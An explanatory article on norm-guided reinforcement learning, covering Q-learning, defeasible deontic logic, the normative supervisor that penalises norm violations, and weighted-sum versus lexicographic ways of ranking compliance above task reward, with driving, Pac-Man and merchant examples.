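# Norm-guided reinforcement learning: training agents with a separate penalty for breaking norms

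## Background: reward-driven agents and norms

Norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) is a method for training software agents to carry out a task while respecting legal, ethical or social norms. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In NGRL, the agent receives a reward for its task, which does not depend on norms, and a separate penalty for each action that breaks a given set of norms.

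Emery Neufeld of TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, proposed norm-guided reinforcement learning (NGRL) in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). The method builds on a module that Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). That module checks the actions available to an already trained agent against a set of norms and removes those that do not comply. NGRL uses the same kind of check during training.

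*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a Luxembourg dissertation that builds on NGRL, places NGRL between two older lines of work. Some researchers write norms in logic and deduce what an agent ought to do. People can inspect this reasoning, but it works poorly in large environments where the outcome of an action is uncertain. Others let the agent learn from data or from punishments, which works in such environments, but nobody can be sure what the agent has learned. NGRL takes its treatment of norms from logic and its way of finding good behaviour from machine learning, so readers need a little background in both.

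### Learning from reward

A driving example can illustrate most of the definitions. In *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld (2023) describes a self-driving car whose planned route leads to a private road that it may not use. In a harder version, the street leading to the private road is one-way, so once the car reaches the private road, it must either drive on or reverse illegally. Neufeld gives no numbers, so the ones that follow are hypothetical.

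At the start the car has two actions, "short" and "long". "Short" takes it down the one-way street to where the private road begins. There it can "enter", which brings it to its destination and earns a task reward of 10, or "reverse", which brings it back to the start. Traffic law forbids both actions. "Long" follows only public roads and breaks no norm, and the car earns the same 10 on its fourth action, counting "long" as the first. Every other action earns 0, and the trip ends on arrival.

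The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

- a set of states (here the start, the end of the one-way street, three points along the long route, and the destination);
- the actions available in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), each giving the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

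The car example is simplified: every action has one certain result, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. Alcaraz gives an MDP in which one action has a 5% chance of moving the agent to a new state and a 95% chance of leaving it where it was. Reinforcement learning is popular largely because it can handle this kind of uncertainty. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A state can be a named place, a list of true statements, a row of measurements or the pixels of a camera image.

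A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. "Take the short way and enter" is a policy for the car only if it also specifies what to do at the points on the long route. The usual way to compare policies is by the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less.

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π

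Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less later rewards count. In problems without a fixed end, γ has to stay below 1, or the sum could grow without limit.

The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the expected discounted total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on. The action a may differ from the one the policy would have picked, so Q-values are well suited to comparing the actions available in a state. An agent that has the Q-values of an optimal policy can behave optimally by choosing an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

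Suppose the car's discount factor γ is 0.9. "Short" earns no immediate reward, and the car receives the reward of 10 for entering the private road one step later, so the task value of "short" at the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the long route, the car receives the 10 three steps later, so the task value of "long" is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. "Short" is therefore the better choice by task reward alone.

These two figures were easy to get because the whole map was in view. An agent in training usually has no such map: it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards until it has tried things out. Q-learning, the algorithm on which NGRL builds, is a way of finding the Q-values regardless. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, here with every entry starting at zero. After each move from s to s′ by action a, it corrects one entry:

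Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the best continuation, as the table currently has it, gives a new estimate of what the action was worth. The update subtracts the old estimate from the new one and adds a fraction α (alpha) of the difference to the table entry. This fraction is the learning rate, and it is also between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the entry would never change, and at α = 1 each new estimate would completely replace the old one.

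Suppose α is 0.5 and the car takes the short route several times. On the first trip, "short" gives no reward and leads to a state whose entries are all 0, so its own entry stays at 0. The car then enters the private road and receives 10, which raises the entry for "enter" from 0 to 5. On the second trip, "short" leads to a state that now has an entry of 5, so its own entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The entry for "enter" rises to 7.5. On the third trip, the entry for "short" reaches 4.5. With more trips, the entry for "enter" approaches 10 and the entry for "short" approaches 9, the value found above by direct calculation.

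In this example, the reward spreads backward from the action that earned it to the earlier action that made it possible. Neufeld attributes an agent's ability to plan to this backward movement. Because a trained agent relies on the finished table alone, Neufeld concludes that information about norms can shape its plans only if it enters the table during training.

The agent also needs to explore. A car that always took the action with the highest entry so far would stick to the first route that earned a reward and never learn how much the other would earn. Agents commonly avoid this by choosing at random with some small probability and taking the action with the highest entry the rest of the time.

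### Several rewards at once

A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary MDP, but replaces the single reward function with a list R₁, …, Rₙ, one for each objective. The agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each objective. After every move, it applies the Q-learning correction to each set, using that objective's reward. NGRL needs only two objectives, the task and compliance with the norms.

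When an agent has two rewards, learning the values is easier than choosing a policy. With one reward the agent can always aim for the highest value, but with two the policy that does best on one may do badly on the other. Neufeld gives the everyday example of someone who wants to save money and also buy groceries. Staying at home is best for saving money but gets no groceries.

Pareto dominance is a way to compare policies without deciding which objective counts for more. One policy strictly dominates another if it does better on every objective. For example, a shopper who brings home more food than another and spends less money strictly dominates the other. A policy weakly dominates another if it does better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest, as when two shoppers bring home the same food but one spends less. Two policies are incomparable if each does better than the other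 on some objective. The Pareto front is the set of policies that remain after removing every strictly dominated one, and multi-objective reinforcement learning aims to find policies on it.

The Pareto front usually contains more than one policy. For the car, the short route along the private road does better on the task and the long route does better on compliance, so neither dominates the other. Choosing between them requires a further decision about how the objectives relate.

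### What norms contain

So far "norm" has meant a simple ban, such as the one on entering a private road. Real bodies of rules also contain obligations and permissions, and deontic logic is the study of how to reason with all three.

Norms that govern conduct are called regulative. An obligation requires something under some condition; for example, a driver must stop when the light is red. Logicians write O(p | q) for "p is obligatory when q holds". A prohibition, F(p | q), is an obligation that requires not-p when q holds. Permissions can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. A strong permission is granted explicitly and can override a prohibition that would otherwise apply.

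Neufeld illustrates this with traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. A human reader sees at once that the permission is an exception to the ban. Because neither rule connects turning right with proceeding, a program needs another type of norm, which states that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs at least one condition for what counts as unsafe, such as moving within one metre of another object.

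Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y". They link concrete events, which a sensor might register, to the abstract terms used to state duties. The program can then reason about a junction step by step. Suppose a car could turn right at a red light. Turning right counts as proceeding, so the ban on proceeding applies. If a cyclist is half a metre from the car's path, the turn counts as unsafe, so the permission to turn does not apply and the turn is a violation. If the junction is empty and nothing else makes the turn unsafe, the permission applies and defeats the ban, so the turn is lawful.

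Alcaraz describes two competing readings of a case in which an obligation conflicts with a permission to do the opposite. On the first, the obligation still holds as an ideal, so someone who uses the permission commits a violation, in a world that is less than ideal. On the second, which Alcaraz traces to Marek Sergot and Henry Prakken, the permission creates an exception and there is no violation. The choice matters for a scheme that punishes violations, because the driver who turns right at an empty junction would be punished only on the first reading. Neufeld's strong permissions follow the second.

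Constitutive norms can also depend on context. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing, unless the person is the shop's manager. These norms can also form chains, in which one abstract term helps define another, so checking norms one at a time can miss a violation. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, considers a hospital rule against violating patient privacy, along with a norm that accessing a certain file counts as violating patient privacy. If someone opens the file, comparing that fact with the prohibition alone reveals no breach, because the prohibition doesn't mention the file. The breach appears only when the two norms are read together.

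An agent must therefore comply with the normative system as a whole. This system consists of the regulative norms, the constitutive norms and a rule for settling conflicts among them, such as a priority ranking.

Norms differ from physical constraints in that people and machines can break them. Neufeld's work deals mainly with obligations that hold at every moment when their condition is true, like the duty to wear a helmet while cycling. Violations of these obligations are easy to locate because they occur at any step where the condition holds but the requirement is not met. A duty to do the shopping at some point today is different, because no single moment without shopping breaks it. Permissions cannot be violated, so a person who may enter a room does nothing wrong by staying outside.

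Many normative systems also regulate what should happen after a violation. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force when another duty has been violated. In the standard example, which the philosopher James Forrester published in 1984, one ought not to murder, but if one does murder, one ought to murder gently. A traffic code could similarly require a driver who has crossed on red to clear the junction without stopping. Neufeld separates two uses of such duties. In some legal settings, fulfilling the later duty makes up for the original breach, as when a person pays compensation. In the murder example, it only keeps a bad act from being worse. Logicians have struggled for decades to formalize these duties, partly because the obvious formalization yields contradictions, such as that the agent ought not to murder at all and also ought to murder gently.

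### Two questions for any reward-based method

Teaching norms through rewards requires turning a system of norms into numbers. Following Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021), Neufeld separates writing the reward function from building it into the agent's learning environment, and concentrates on the writing. That means deciding which actions to punish in which states, and how severely.

Much of the earlier research on ethical reinforcement learning had answered both questions by hand. Neufeld complains that several of these methods reward and punish whatever their designers consider praiseworthy or wrong, without a systematic procedure for choosing. Some researchers had tried to avoid hand-written rewards by learning from human demonstrations or feedback. Neufeld objects that there may not be enough data for a given task, and that nobody has proposed a way to verify that the people in the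 data were behaving ethically.

Choosing the size of each penalty is difficult because a legal code doesn't specify how many points of task reward to deduct for a violation. The 10 points the car earns for arriving are arbitrary. If the designer had chosen 1,000 instead, the car would still prefer the same route without penalties, but a penalty that was large enough to deter it before might now be too small. A designer who adds penalties directly to the task reward must therefore tune them to that reward and retune them whenever it changes.

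Deciding which actions to punish can be harder than in the car example, where a designer could list both forbidden moves in a table. At a junction governed by the red-light rule, the answer depends on the colour of the light, the direction of the turn and the distance to every nearby object, and amending any one norm can change it. Nobody could write out all those cases in advance. Neufeld proposes deriving the answer afresh for each state and action by giving the norms and the current facts to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties that allows for exceptions.

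## Turning a set of norms into a penalty

In NGRL, the module that Neufeld and colleagues built to filter the actions of trained agents decides during training whether each action deserves a penalty. They call it the normative supervisor. To compute a penalty, it goes through four steps:

1. A labelling function lists the basic facts that are true in the current state, such as the positions of nearby objects.
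2. A translator turns these labels into logical facts and the norms into logical rules.
3. SPINdle, an open-source theorem prover, works out what follows from the facts and rules, including which actions are forbidden.
4. The non-compliance function returns a fixed negative number p if the action is a violation and 0 if it is not.

None of these steps uses the transition probabilities, so the supervisor suits an agent that has no model of its environment. Nobody has to label every state in advance, either. Alcaraz points out that a program can compute a state's labels when the agent enters it, which helps when there are infinitely many states.

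### Rules that allow exceptions

In legal reasoning, new information can defeat a conclusion that would otherwise stand. For example, a driver who learns that a turn is safe may no longer be bound by the ban on turning at a red light. Defeasible deontic logic can represent this, whereas in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. It is also one of the few deontic logics with a working theorem prover. The supervisor uses the version that Guido Governatori and colleagues set out in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012).

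A rule in this logic has any number of conditions on the left and one conclusion on the right. The letter C marks a constitutive rule, whose conclusion is a fact. The letter O marks a regulative rule, whose conclusion is a duty, so "red ⇒O ¬turn" means that when the light is red, it is obligatory not to turn. The shape of the arrow shows how firmly the conclusion follows:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. "Object within one metre →C unsafe" is an example.
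- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it, as with "red ⇒O ¬turn".
- A defeater (⇝) establishes nothing by itself and can only block a defeasible rule. "Safe ⇝O turn" blocks the ban on turning without creating a duty to turn.

Defeaters are how the supervisor represents strong permissions. Weak permissions need no rule at all.

A superiority relation, written >, ranks rules that conflict. Suppose a police officer waves the car through the red light, and a third rule, "waved ⇒O turn", makes it obligatory to follow the signal. If this rule ranks above the ban, the car must turn. If neither ranks above the other, neither an obligation to turn nor a prohibition on turning follows.

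The facts, the regulative rules, the constitutive rules and the superiority relation together form a defeasible theory. SPINdle attaches a tag to each statement in the theory. The tag +∂O p means that the obligation of p is defeasibly provable, and +∂C p means that p is defeasibly provable as a fact. A minus sign marks a failure to prove the statement. SPINdle assigns −∂C p when it can prove the opposite of p or when an exhaustive search finds no proof of p. The tags +Δ and −Δ show whether a statement follows from facts and strict rules alone.

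*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a defeasible proof as an argument in three phases. To prove that p is obligatory, one first finds a strict or defeasible rule that concludes p and whose conditions all hold. One then considers every rule for the opposite conclusion, including defeaters. Finally, one rebuts each of these rules by showing that one of its conditions fails or by finding an applicable rule for p that ranks above it. The proof also fails if the opposite conclusion follows from strict rules and facts alone.

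In the red-light example, the permission applies when the turn is safe. The ban does not outrank the permission, so the prohibition can no longer be proved. If the designer had written the ban as a strict rule, it would still hold despite the permission. Neufeld and colleagues therefore write even a lone prohibition as a defeasible rule, since someone may want to add an exception later.

### The non-compliance function and the compliance MDP

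Neufeld writes Th(s, N) for the theory that the supervisor builds from a state s and a normative system N. The theory contains the translated labels and norms, along with non-concurrence constraints, which express that the agent can take only one action at a time. For example, if braking is obligatory, these constraints make every other action forbidden.

With this theory in hand, the original 2022 definition of the non-compliance function is short:

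R_N,p(s, a) = p if Th(s, N) ⊢ +∂O ¬a, and 0 otherwise, where p < 0

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". The function returns the penalty p exactly when the prover can derive that action a is forbidden in state s. For the car in the previous section, it would return p for "enter" and "reverse" at the end of the one-way street and 0 for every other action. It never returns a positive number, so complying avoids the penalty but adds no reward.

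The next step is to add this function to the agent's original decision problem. If the agent was learning its task in the MDP ⟨S, A, R_x, P⟩, where R_x is the task reward, the compliance MDP is

M_N,p = ⟨S, A, (R_x, R_N,p), P⟩

This is a multi-objective MDP with two rewards, one for the task and one for compliance. The set of actions A is unchanged, so the agent can still take a forbidden action during training, and it learns the penalty for that action by taking it. The designer still has to choose p, but its size does not affect which policies are maximally compliant.

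### A derivation in Pac-Man

Neufeld's example of an abstract duty comes from the arcade game Pac-Man. The player's character, Pac-Man, moves through a maze eating food pellets and loses if a ghost catches him. After he eats a special power pellet, the ghosts become "scared", and he can eat them for extra points. Earlier researchers had studied a "vegan" version in which Pac-Man may not eat ghosts. Neufeld produces the same ban indirectly, from a duty of benevolence and a few norms about what counts as what:

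- Pac-Man ought to be benevolent.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
- Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
- Moving into the same cell as a scared blue ghost counts as eating it.

Nothing here defines benevolence. The norms only give one way of failing at it, and a designer could add others.

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 1 of the maze and a scared blue ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 3. If Pac-Man moves north, they may end up in the same cell, because the ghost moves at random. To be cautious, the supervisor treats an action that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating it. A ghost is therefore "in north range" if it is at most one step from the cell directly north of Pac-Man.

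The 2022 test looks for a ban on the action itself, so the ban has to pass from the abstract duty down to the move. The supervisor achieves this by reversing the direction of the norms about actions. If eating a ghost counts as eating a person, then a ban on eating persons implies a ban on eating ghosts. Written this way, the example needs five rules:

- r1: pacman(2,1), ghost(2,3) →C north_range
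- r2: ⇒O benevolent
- r3: O(benevolent) ⇒O ¬eat_person
- r4: O(¬eat_person) ⇒O ¬eat_blue_ghost
- r5: scared, north_range, O(¬eat_blue_ghost) ⇒O ¬north

The labelling function supplies the two positions and the fact "scared". From r1, SPINdle derives that the ghost is in north range. Rule r2 has no conditions and no rule opposes it, so benevolence is obligatory. Rule r3 then makes it obligatory not to eat a person, and r4 makes it obligatory not to eat a blue ghost. All three conditions of r5 now hold, so moving north is forbidden and the non-compliance function returns p. Moving east would take Pac-Man away from the ghost, and no rule forbids it, so the function returns 0. If the ghost were not scared, one condition of r5 would fail, and the function would return 0 for moving north too.

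Rules like r1 depend on where the characters are. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate new ones for each state than to give the prover a set covering every position in the maze.

Now suppose the designer gives Pac-Man explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. The translator adds a single defeater:

- r6: ⇝O eat_blue_ghost

Rule r6 opposes the conclusion of r4, and r4 does not outrank it. SPINdle can no longer prove that eating a blue ghost is forbidden, so one of r5's conditions is not met and moving north brings no penalty. The duty of benevolence and the ban on eating persons both remain. In a larger maze with an added orange ghost, which also counts as a person, eating the orange ghost would still bring a penalty. When Neufeld trained agents under the permission in a small maze with one blue ghost, they ate ghosts as often as an agent trained without norms.

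### Two definitions of a violation

A ban on an abstract action can be passed down to concrete actions because it rules out every way of doing that action. But a duty to do something doesn't make any single way of doing it obligatory, since the person can choose among them.

Neufeld shows in the 2024 paper that this difference makes the 2022 test fail. The example comes from a game called the Travelling Merchant, in which the agent is a merchant who crosses a map, collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant can then fight, try to escape or give up its goods by unloading. Under a "pacifist" normative system, a merchant under attack in a dangerous area has to negotiate, and unloading counts as negotiating. Neufeld then adds a norm that singing also counts as negotiating. The merchant should now be free to sing or unload, but should get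 a penalty for fighting.

To apply the 2022 test, the translator needs rules that carry the duty to negotiate down to the available actions. The obvious candidates are

- O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
- O(negotiate) ⇒O sing

Both rules apply during an attack. But the merchant can take only one action at a time, so under the non-concurrence constraints a duty to unload forbids singing, and a duty to sing forbids unloading. This gives the theory a conflict that the original norms did not have. Ranking one rule above the other would not help, because it would forbid one of two acceptable actions. Dropping the non-concurrence constraints removes the conflict, but also the only way to derive a ban on fighting. Neufeld accepts that some general translation might exist, but prefers to replace the test.

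The 2024 test asks whether the agent has failed to do something obligatory. For this, the theory has to include the action that the agent takes, so the supervisor adds it as a fact. It also adds the negation of every label that is not true in the state. The set of violations is then

viol(s, a) = { ¬l : the theory proves +∂O l and −∂C l }

where l is any literal, meaning a basic statement or its negation. In words, there is a violation whenever l is obligatory and the prover cannot show that l is the case. Someone who ought to buy milk and does not buy it is in violation, and so is someone who ought not to spend money and spends it.

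Constitutive norms can now keep their natural direction: "sing →C negotiate" and "unload, attacked →C negotiate". If the merchant sings, the prover derives that it negotiates, the duty is met and the set of violations is empty. Unloading gives the same result by the other rule. If the merchant fights, nothing establishes that it negotiates, and the set contains a violation. The non-compliance function keeps its form with a new condition:

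R_N,p(s, a) = p if viol(s, a) is not empty, and 0 otherwise

One run of SPINdle per action is still enough. The same run also gives the number of violations, which is useful when the agent cannot avoid committing at least one.

The 2024 test requires different things of whoever writes the norms, as the Pac-Man example shows. When the norms are written in their natural direction, the theory has rules for proving that Pac-Man is not benevolent but none for proving that he is. If he moves east, away from the ghost, the prover cannot show that he is benevolent. Benevolence is obligatory, so this harmless move counts as a violation under the definition. The designer has to add a default, "⇒C benevolent", under which Pac-Man counts as benevolent unless proven otherwise.

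The permission to eat blue ghosts also stops working under the 2024 translation. It is a defeater that can block only a duty not to eat blue ghosts, and no rule in the translation derives that duty. Eating a blue ghost still counts as failing to be benevolent, so the penalty still applies. The permission would take effect only if it were an exception to the duty of benevolence, such as "eat_blue_ghost ⇝O ¬benevolent". The permission to turn right at a red light has the same problem, because it concerns turning while the ban concerns proceeding.

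Neufeld's 2024 experiments could not have exposed either difficulty, because the merchant's norms include no permissions and their only prohibition, on being in a dangerous area, refers directly to a label. Both difficulties are easy to fix, but a normative system written for one test cannot be reused with the other without changes. Alcaraz uses a definition of violation close to the 2024 one but treats prohibitions separately. An agent breaks a prohibition only if the forbidden thing can be inferred, so a prohibition on an abstract act needs no default.

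### Computing the penalties in advance

Running a theorem prover at every step of training takes time. SPINdle's running time is proportional to the size of the theory, and a single run is usually fast. In vegan Pac-Man, where theories rarely exceeded 50 rules, Neufeld and colleagues measured an average of 1.1 milliseconds per run and a maximum of 97 milliseconds. But an agent may train for thousands or millions of episodes, each with many steps.

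Many of these runs repeat earlier work, because the supervisor receives only a state's labels and always gives the same result for the same labels and action. Neufeld therefore proposes a normative filter, a table that the designer computes once before training. It stores the number of violations for every combination of labels and every action. During training, the agent looks up the entry and receives p if the number is above zero. The same table can replace the prover in a runtime filter.

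The drawback is that the prover has to run once for each action and each combination of labels. Each label can be true or false, so n labels give 2ⁿ combinations. At 1.1 milliseconds per run, 20 labels would take about 19 minutes for each action, and 40 labels about 38 years. Neufeld reduces the number of combinations by leaving out labels that don't appear in any norm, since these cannot affect the result. Leaving out combinations that never occur, such as a character being in two places at once, would reduce it further, but the published algorithm does not do this.

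In the merchant game, leaving out irrelevant labels makes an enormous difference. The game has 38 possible labels, which would give about 275 billion combinations. The pacifist norms mention only two of them, whether the merchant is in a dangerous area and whether bandits are attacking, so four combinations are enough. Neufeld reports that building the filter took 484 milliseconds. The reported training times were:

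| Training episodes | With the prover (ms) | With the filter (ms) | With the filter, including construction (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 | 487.34 |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 | 504.85 |

Excluding construction, the filter cut training time by about 99.5%. With construction included, the saving is about a third at 500 episodes and 89% at 3,000, and it grows with longer training.

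The absolute times are surprisingly short. At 500 episodes, training with the prover took about 1.5 milliseconds per episode, which is barely enough time to run SPINdle at every step. The ratio between the two methods' times is therefore safer to rely on than the times themselves, but it comes from a case with only two relevant labels. A traffic code would mention far more, and the construction time could then determine whether the filter is usable.

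### What the penalty takes for granted

SPINdle's conclusions can be wrong if the labels or rules it receives are wrong or incomplete. Neufeld and colleagues say that in complex applications, accurate reasoning about norms will depend on how well the agent can approximate the relevant features of its environment. For example, if a car fails to detect a cyclist, SPINdle receives no label for the cyclist, and the car gets no penalty for an unsafe turn.

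Labels can mislead even when they are accurate. In Pac-Man, a ghost that is not yet scared may move into the cell with the power pellet at the same moment as Pac-Man. The game makes the ghost scared as soon as Pac-Man arrives and only then determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost. The label "scared" was false when Pac-Man chose the move, so no violation could be derived. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that commits to an action it believes is right before its circumstances change. Under NGRL, such a move therefore carries no penalty, and more training would not teach the agent to avoid it.

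The supervisor's caution produces errors in the other direction. Pac-Man receives a penalty for moving towards a scared ghost even if the ghost then moves away and survives. The penalty depends only on the state and the chosen action, so the number of penalties can differ from the number of ghosts eaten. To make the two match, a designer would have to wait for the outcome and label that as well.

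The translation must also preserve the meaning of the norms, and much of this work is manual. To connect a ban on eating ghosts with a move to the north, Neufeld and colleagues had to use their knowledge of the game to specify when a ghost is within reach. The singing merchant example shows how an error can go unnoticed at this stage. The 2021 supervisor already handled constitutive norms incorrectly, but this caused no visible trouble as long as the examples contained only bans on abstract actions.

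Designers often have to write the norms by hand, and finding all the circumstances in which a norm does not apply can be even harder. Alcaraz thinks this manual work limits how far such methods can scale. Alcaraz's dissertation offers an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour, but someone has to supply the norm first. Neufeld notes that if a norm turns out after training to be too permissive, the designer has to repair the formalization and retrain the agent from scratch.

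## Weighing compliance against the task, or ranking it first

An agent with separate Q-values for its task and for compliance needs a way to choose an action when the two favor different ones, as they do for the car at the start of its trip. Neufeld defines the policy the agent should learn, then tests two ways of finding it, a weighted sum and a strict ranking.

### Maximally compliant policies

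Let V_N^π(s) be the value of state s under policy π when only the penalties count. Neufeld defines two kinds of policy:

- A policy is maximally compliant if, in every state, its V_N is the highest that any policy attains there.
- A maximally compliant policy is optimal if, in every state, its task value is the highest that any maximally compliant policy attains there.

The 2022 paper calls these policies "ethical" and "ethical-optimal".

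Suppose the penalty is −1. At the start, the long route has a compliance value of 0 and the short route has a value of −0.9, because the violation comes one step later. A maximally compliant car therefore takes the long route. At the end of the one-way street, "enter" and "reverse" each break a norm once. After entering, the car has arrived, and after reversing, it can take the long route without another violation, so both actions have a compliance value of −1. There are therefore two maximally compliant policies, which differ only in what the car does there. Entering has a task value of 10, while reversing and then taking the long route has a value of 0.9 × 7.29 ≈ 6.56. The optimal maximally compliant policy is therefore to take the long route from the start, but to enter the private road if the car is ever at the end of the one-way street.

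Neufeld adapted these definitions from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021), who use the term "ethical embedding" for building ethical rewards into a learning environment. Neufeld notes in the 2024 paper that this line of work assumes that an ethical policy exists, meaning one under which no violations occur. Such a policy exists for a car at the start of its trip, but not for a car that begins at the end of the one-way street.

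Neufeld's own definition needs no such assumption. With finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some policy always attains the highest compliance value in every state. But a maximally compliant policy may still break norms, as every such policy does from the end of the one-way street. Only a compliance value of exactly 0 means that the agent has no chance of committing a violation.

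A maximally compliant policy does not always commit the fewest violations either, because later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.9, violations on the eighth and ninth actions add up to a discounted penalty of about 0.91, less than the penalty of 1 for a single violation on the first action.

### The weighted sum

The weighted sum turns the two values into one number:

V_w^π(s) = V_x^π(s) + w · V_N^π(s), where w > 0

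V_x is the task value. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the task can keep a weight of 1. For the car, the short route is worth 9 − 0.9w and the long route is worth 7.29, so the long route is worth more when w exceeds 1.9. At a lower weight the car takes the private road, and at exactly 1.9 the two routes tie.

Neufeld states as a general proposition that if a maximally compliant policy exists, then for some weight, every policy that maximizes the weighted sum is an optimal maximally compliant one. For the proof, Neufeld cites a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. If that theorem requires a violation-free policy to exist, it does not cover a car that starts at the end of the one-way street. A short argument covers such cases too, provided there are finitely many states and actions.

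There are then only finitely many policies, since each assigns one action to every state. Let D be the largest difference in task value between any two policies in the same state. Let δ (delta) be the smallest nonzero gap between a policy's compliance value in a state and the best compliance value possible there. If the compliance weight w is larger than D/δ, a policy that falls short in some state loses at least w · δ there, which is more than the D it could gain on the task. Only maximally compliant policies can therefore maximize the weighted sum in every state. These all have the same compliance values, so their weighted sums differ only in task value.

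For the car, D is 10 and δ is 0.9, so any weight above 11.1 is certain to work, though the true minimum is 1.9.

Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, is a way to find the minimum. Ordinary value iteration works on an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are known. It repeatedly replaces each Q-value with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The convex hull version stores a set of pairs in place of each single number, and each pair gives the task value and the compliance value of one way to continue. In each round, the algorithm

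1. gathers the pairs of all the actions available in the next state;
2. discards every pair that no weight would make the best;
3. discounts the remaining pairs, averages over the possible outcomes and adds the two immediate rewards.

The algorithm ends with the values of every policy that is optimal for some weight. For the car at the start, these are only (9, −0.9) and (7.29, 0). Driving down the one-way street, reversing and then taking the long route would give (5.90, −0.9). The algorithm discards this policy because it does worse on the task than (9, −0.9) and no better on compliance.

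Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler explain in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* how a designer can then find the weight by linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The car example has only one inequality, 7.29 > 9 − 0.9w.

The method takes a lot of computation, and it needs the transition probabilities, which NGRL doesn't otherwise need. Neufeld and colleagues estimate the computation at roughly the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is more than a trillion for 4 actions and 20 states. They cite an earlier experiment in a fairly small environment that needed up to 256 GB of memory to find the weights for two norms. In larger environments, they search for weights by trying different values.

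A weighted sum also cannot produce every reasonable compromise. Suppose a third road has a task value of 8 and a compliance value of −0.5, because on some days the car gets stuck there and has to reverse illegally. At a weight of 1.9, the short and long routes are both worth 7.29 and the third road 7.05. The short route is better than the third road at lower weights, and the long route is better at higher ones, so no weight makes the car choose the third road, even though neither of the other routes dominates it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) lists this among the drawbacks of weighted sums. It matters to designers who want something less strict than maximal compliance, since a large enough weight always selects an optimal maximally compliant policy.

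### Strict ranking

Strict ranking needs no weight. The agent looks only at compliance and uses the task value to break ties. Neufeld implements this with thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, a method that goes back to Gábor and colleagues (1998) and that Vamplew and colleagues simplified in 2011. It suits problems with one objective to maximize and others that only have to be good enough. Each objective i has a threshold C_i, and the agent treats all values above the threshold as equal:

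CQ_i(s, a) = min(Q_i(s, a), C_i)

The objective to be maximized, here the task, gets an infinite threshold, so its values stay as they are. For compliance, Neufeld sets the threshold at 0. In each state s, the agent then takes three steps:

1. It finds the actions with the highest CQ-value for compliance. Neufeld calls this set eth(s).
2. Among these, it finds the actions with the highest task value. This set is opt(s).
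3. It takes any action from opt(s).

At the start, eth(s) contains only "long", so the task values play no role. At the end of the one-way street, "enter" and "reverse" tie at −1, and the car picks "enter" because it has the higher task value. The resulting policy is the optimal maximally compliant policy. Neufeld's second proposition generalizes the result. With the threshold at 0, an agent that always picks from opt(s) follows an optimal maximally compliant policy. The proof uses the fact that penalties are never positive, so no compliance value can exceed 0. The threshold therefore leaves every compliance value unchanged, and picking from eth(s) means picking an action with the highest compliance value.

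A threshold below 0 gives the car some leeway but does not limit its total violations, because a Q-value covers only future penalties. At −1, for instance, both routes count as good enough at the start, and the car takes the short one. After its first violation, the car can again treat a future penalty of 1 as acceptable, so it can keep committing violations for as long as it travels. Tercan and Prabhu report that Vamplew and colleagues had already found that the method fails when the objective with the threshold brings rewards along the way, because it cannot account for rewards already received. Compliance is such an objective, since a penalty can come at any step. A threshold of 0 avoids the problem because it allows no leeway.

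Neufeld compared the two methods in the small Pac-Man maze, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it over 1,000. Both agents learned the same policy. They won 82% of their games and ate 142 ghosts, while an agent trained without norms won 68.5% and ate 851. Under the two propositions, the methods agree if the weight is large enough and the Q-values are correct. An agent has correct Q-values only after sufficient training, so the 142 ghosts eaten do not contradict the propositions.

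### Why the size of the penalty does not matter, and where it returns

Neufeld proves that if a policy is maximally compliant under one negative value of the penalty p, it is maximally compliant under any other negative value.

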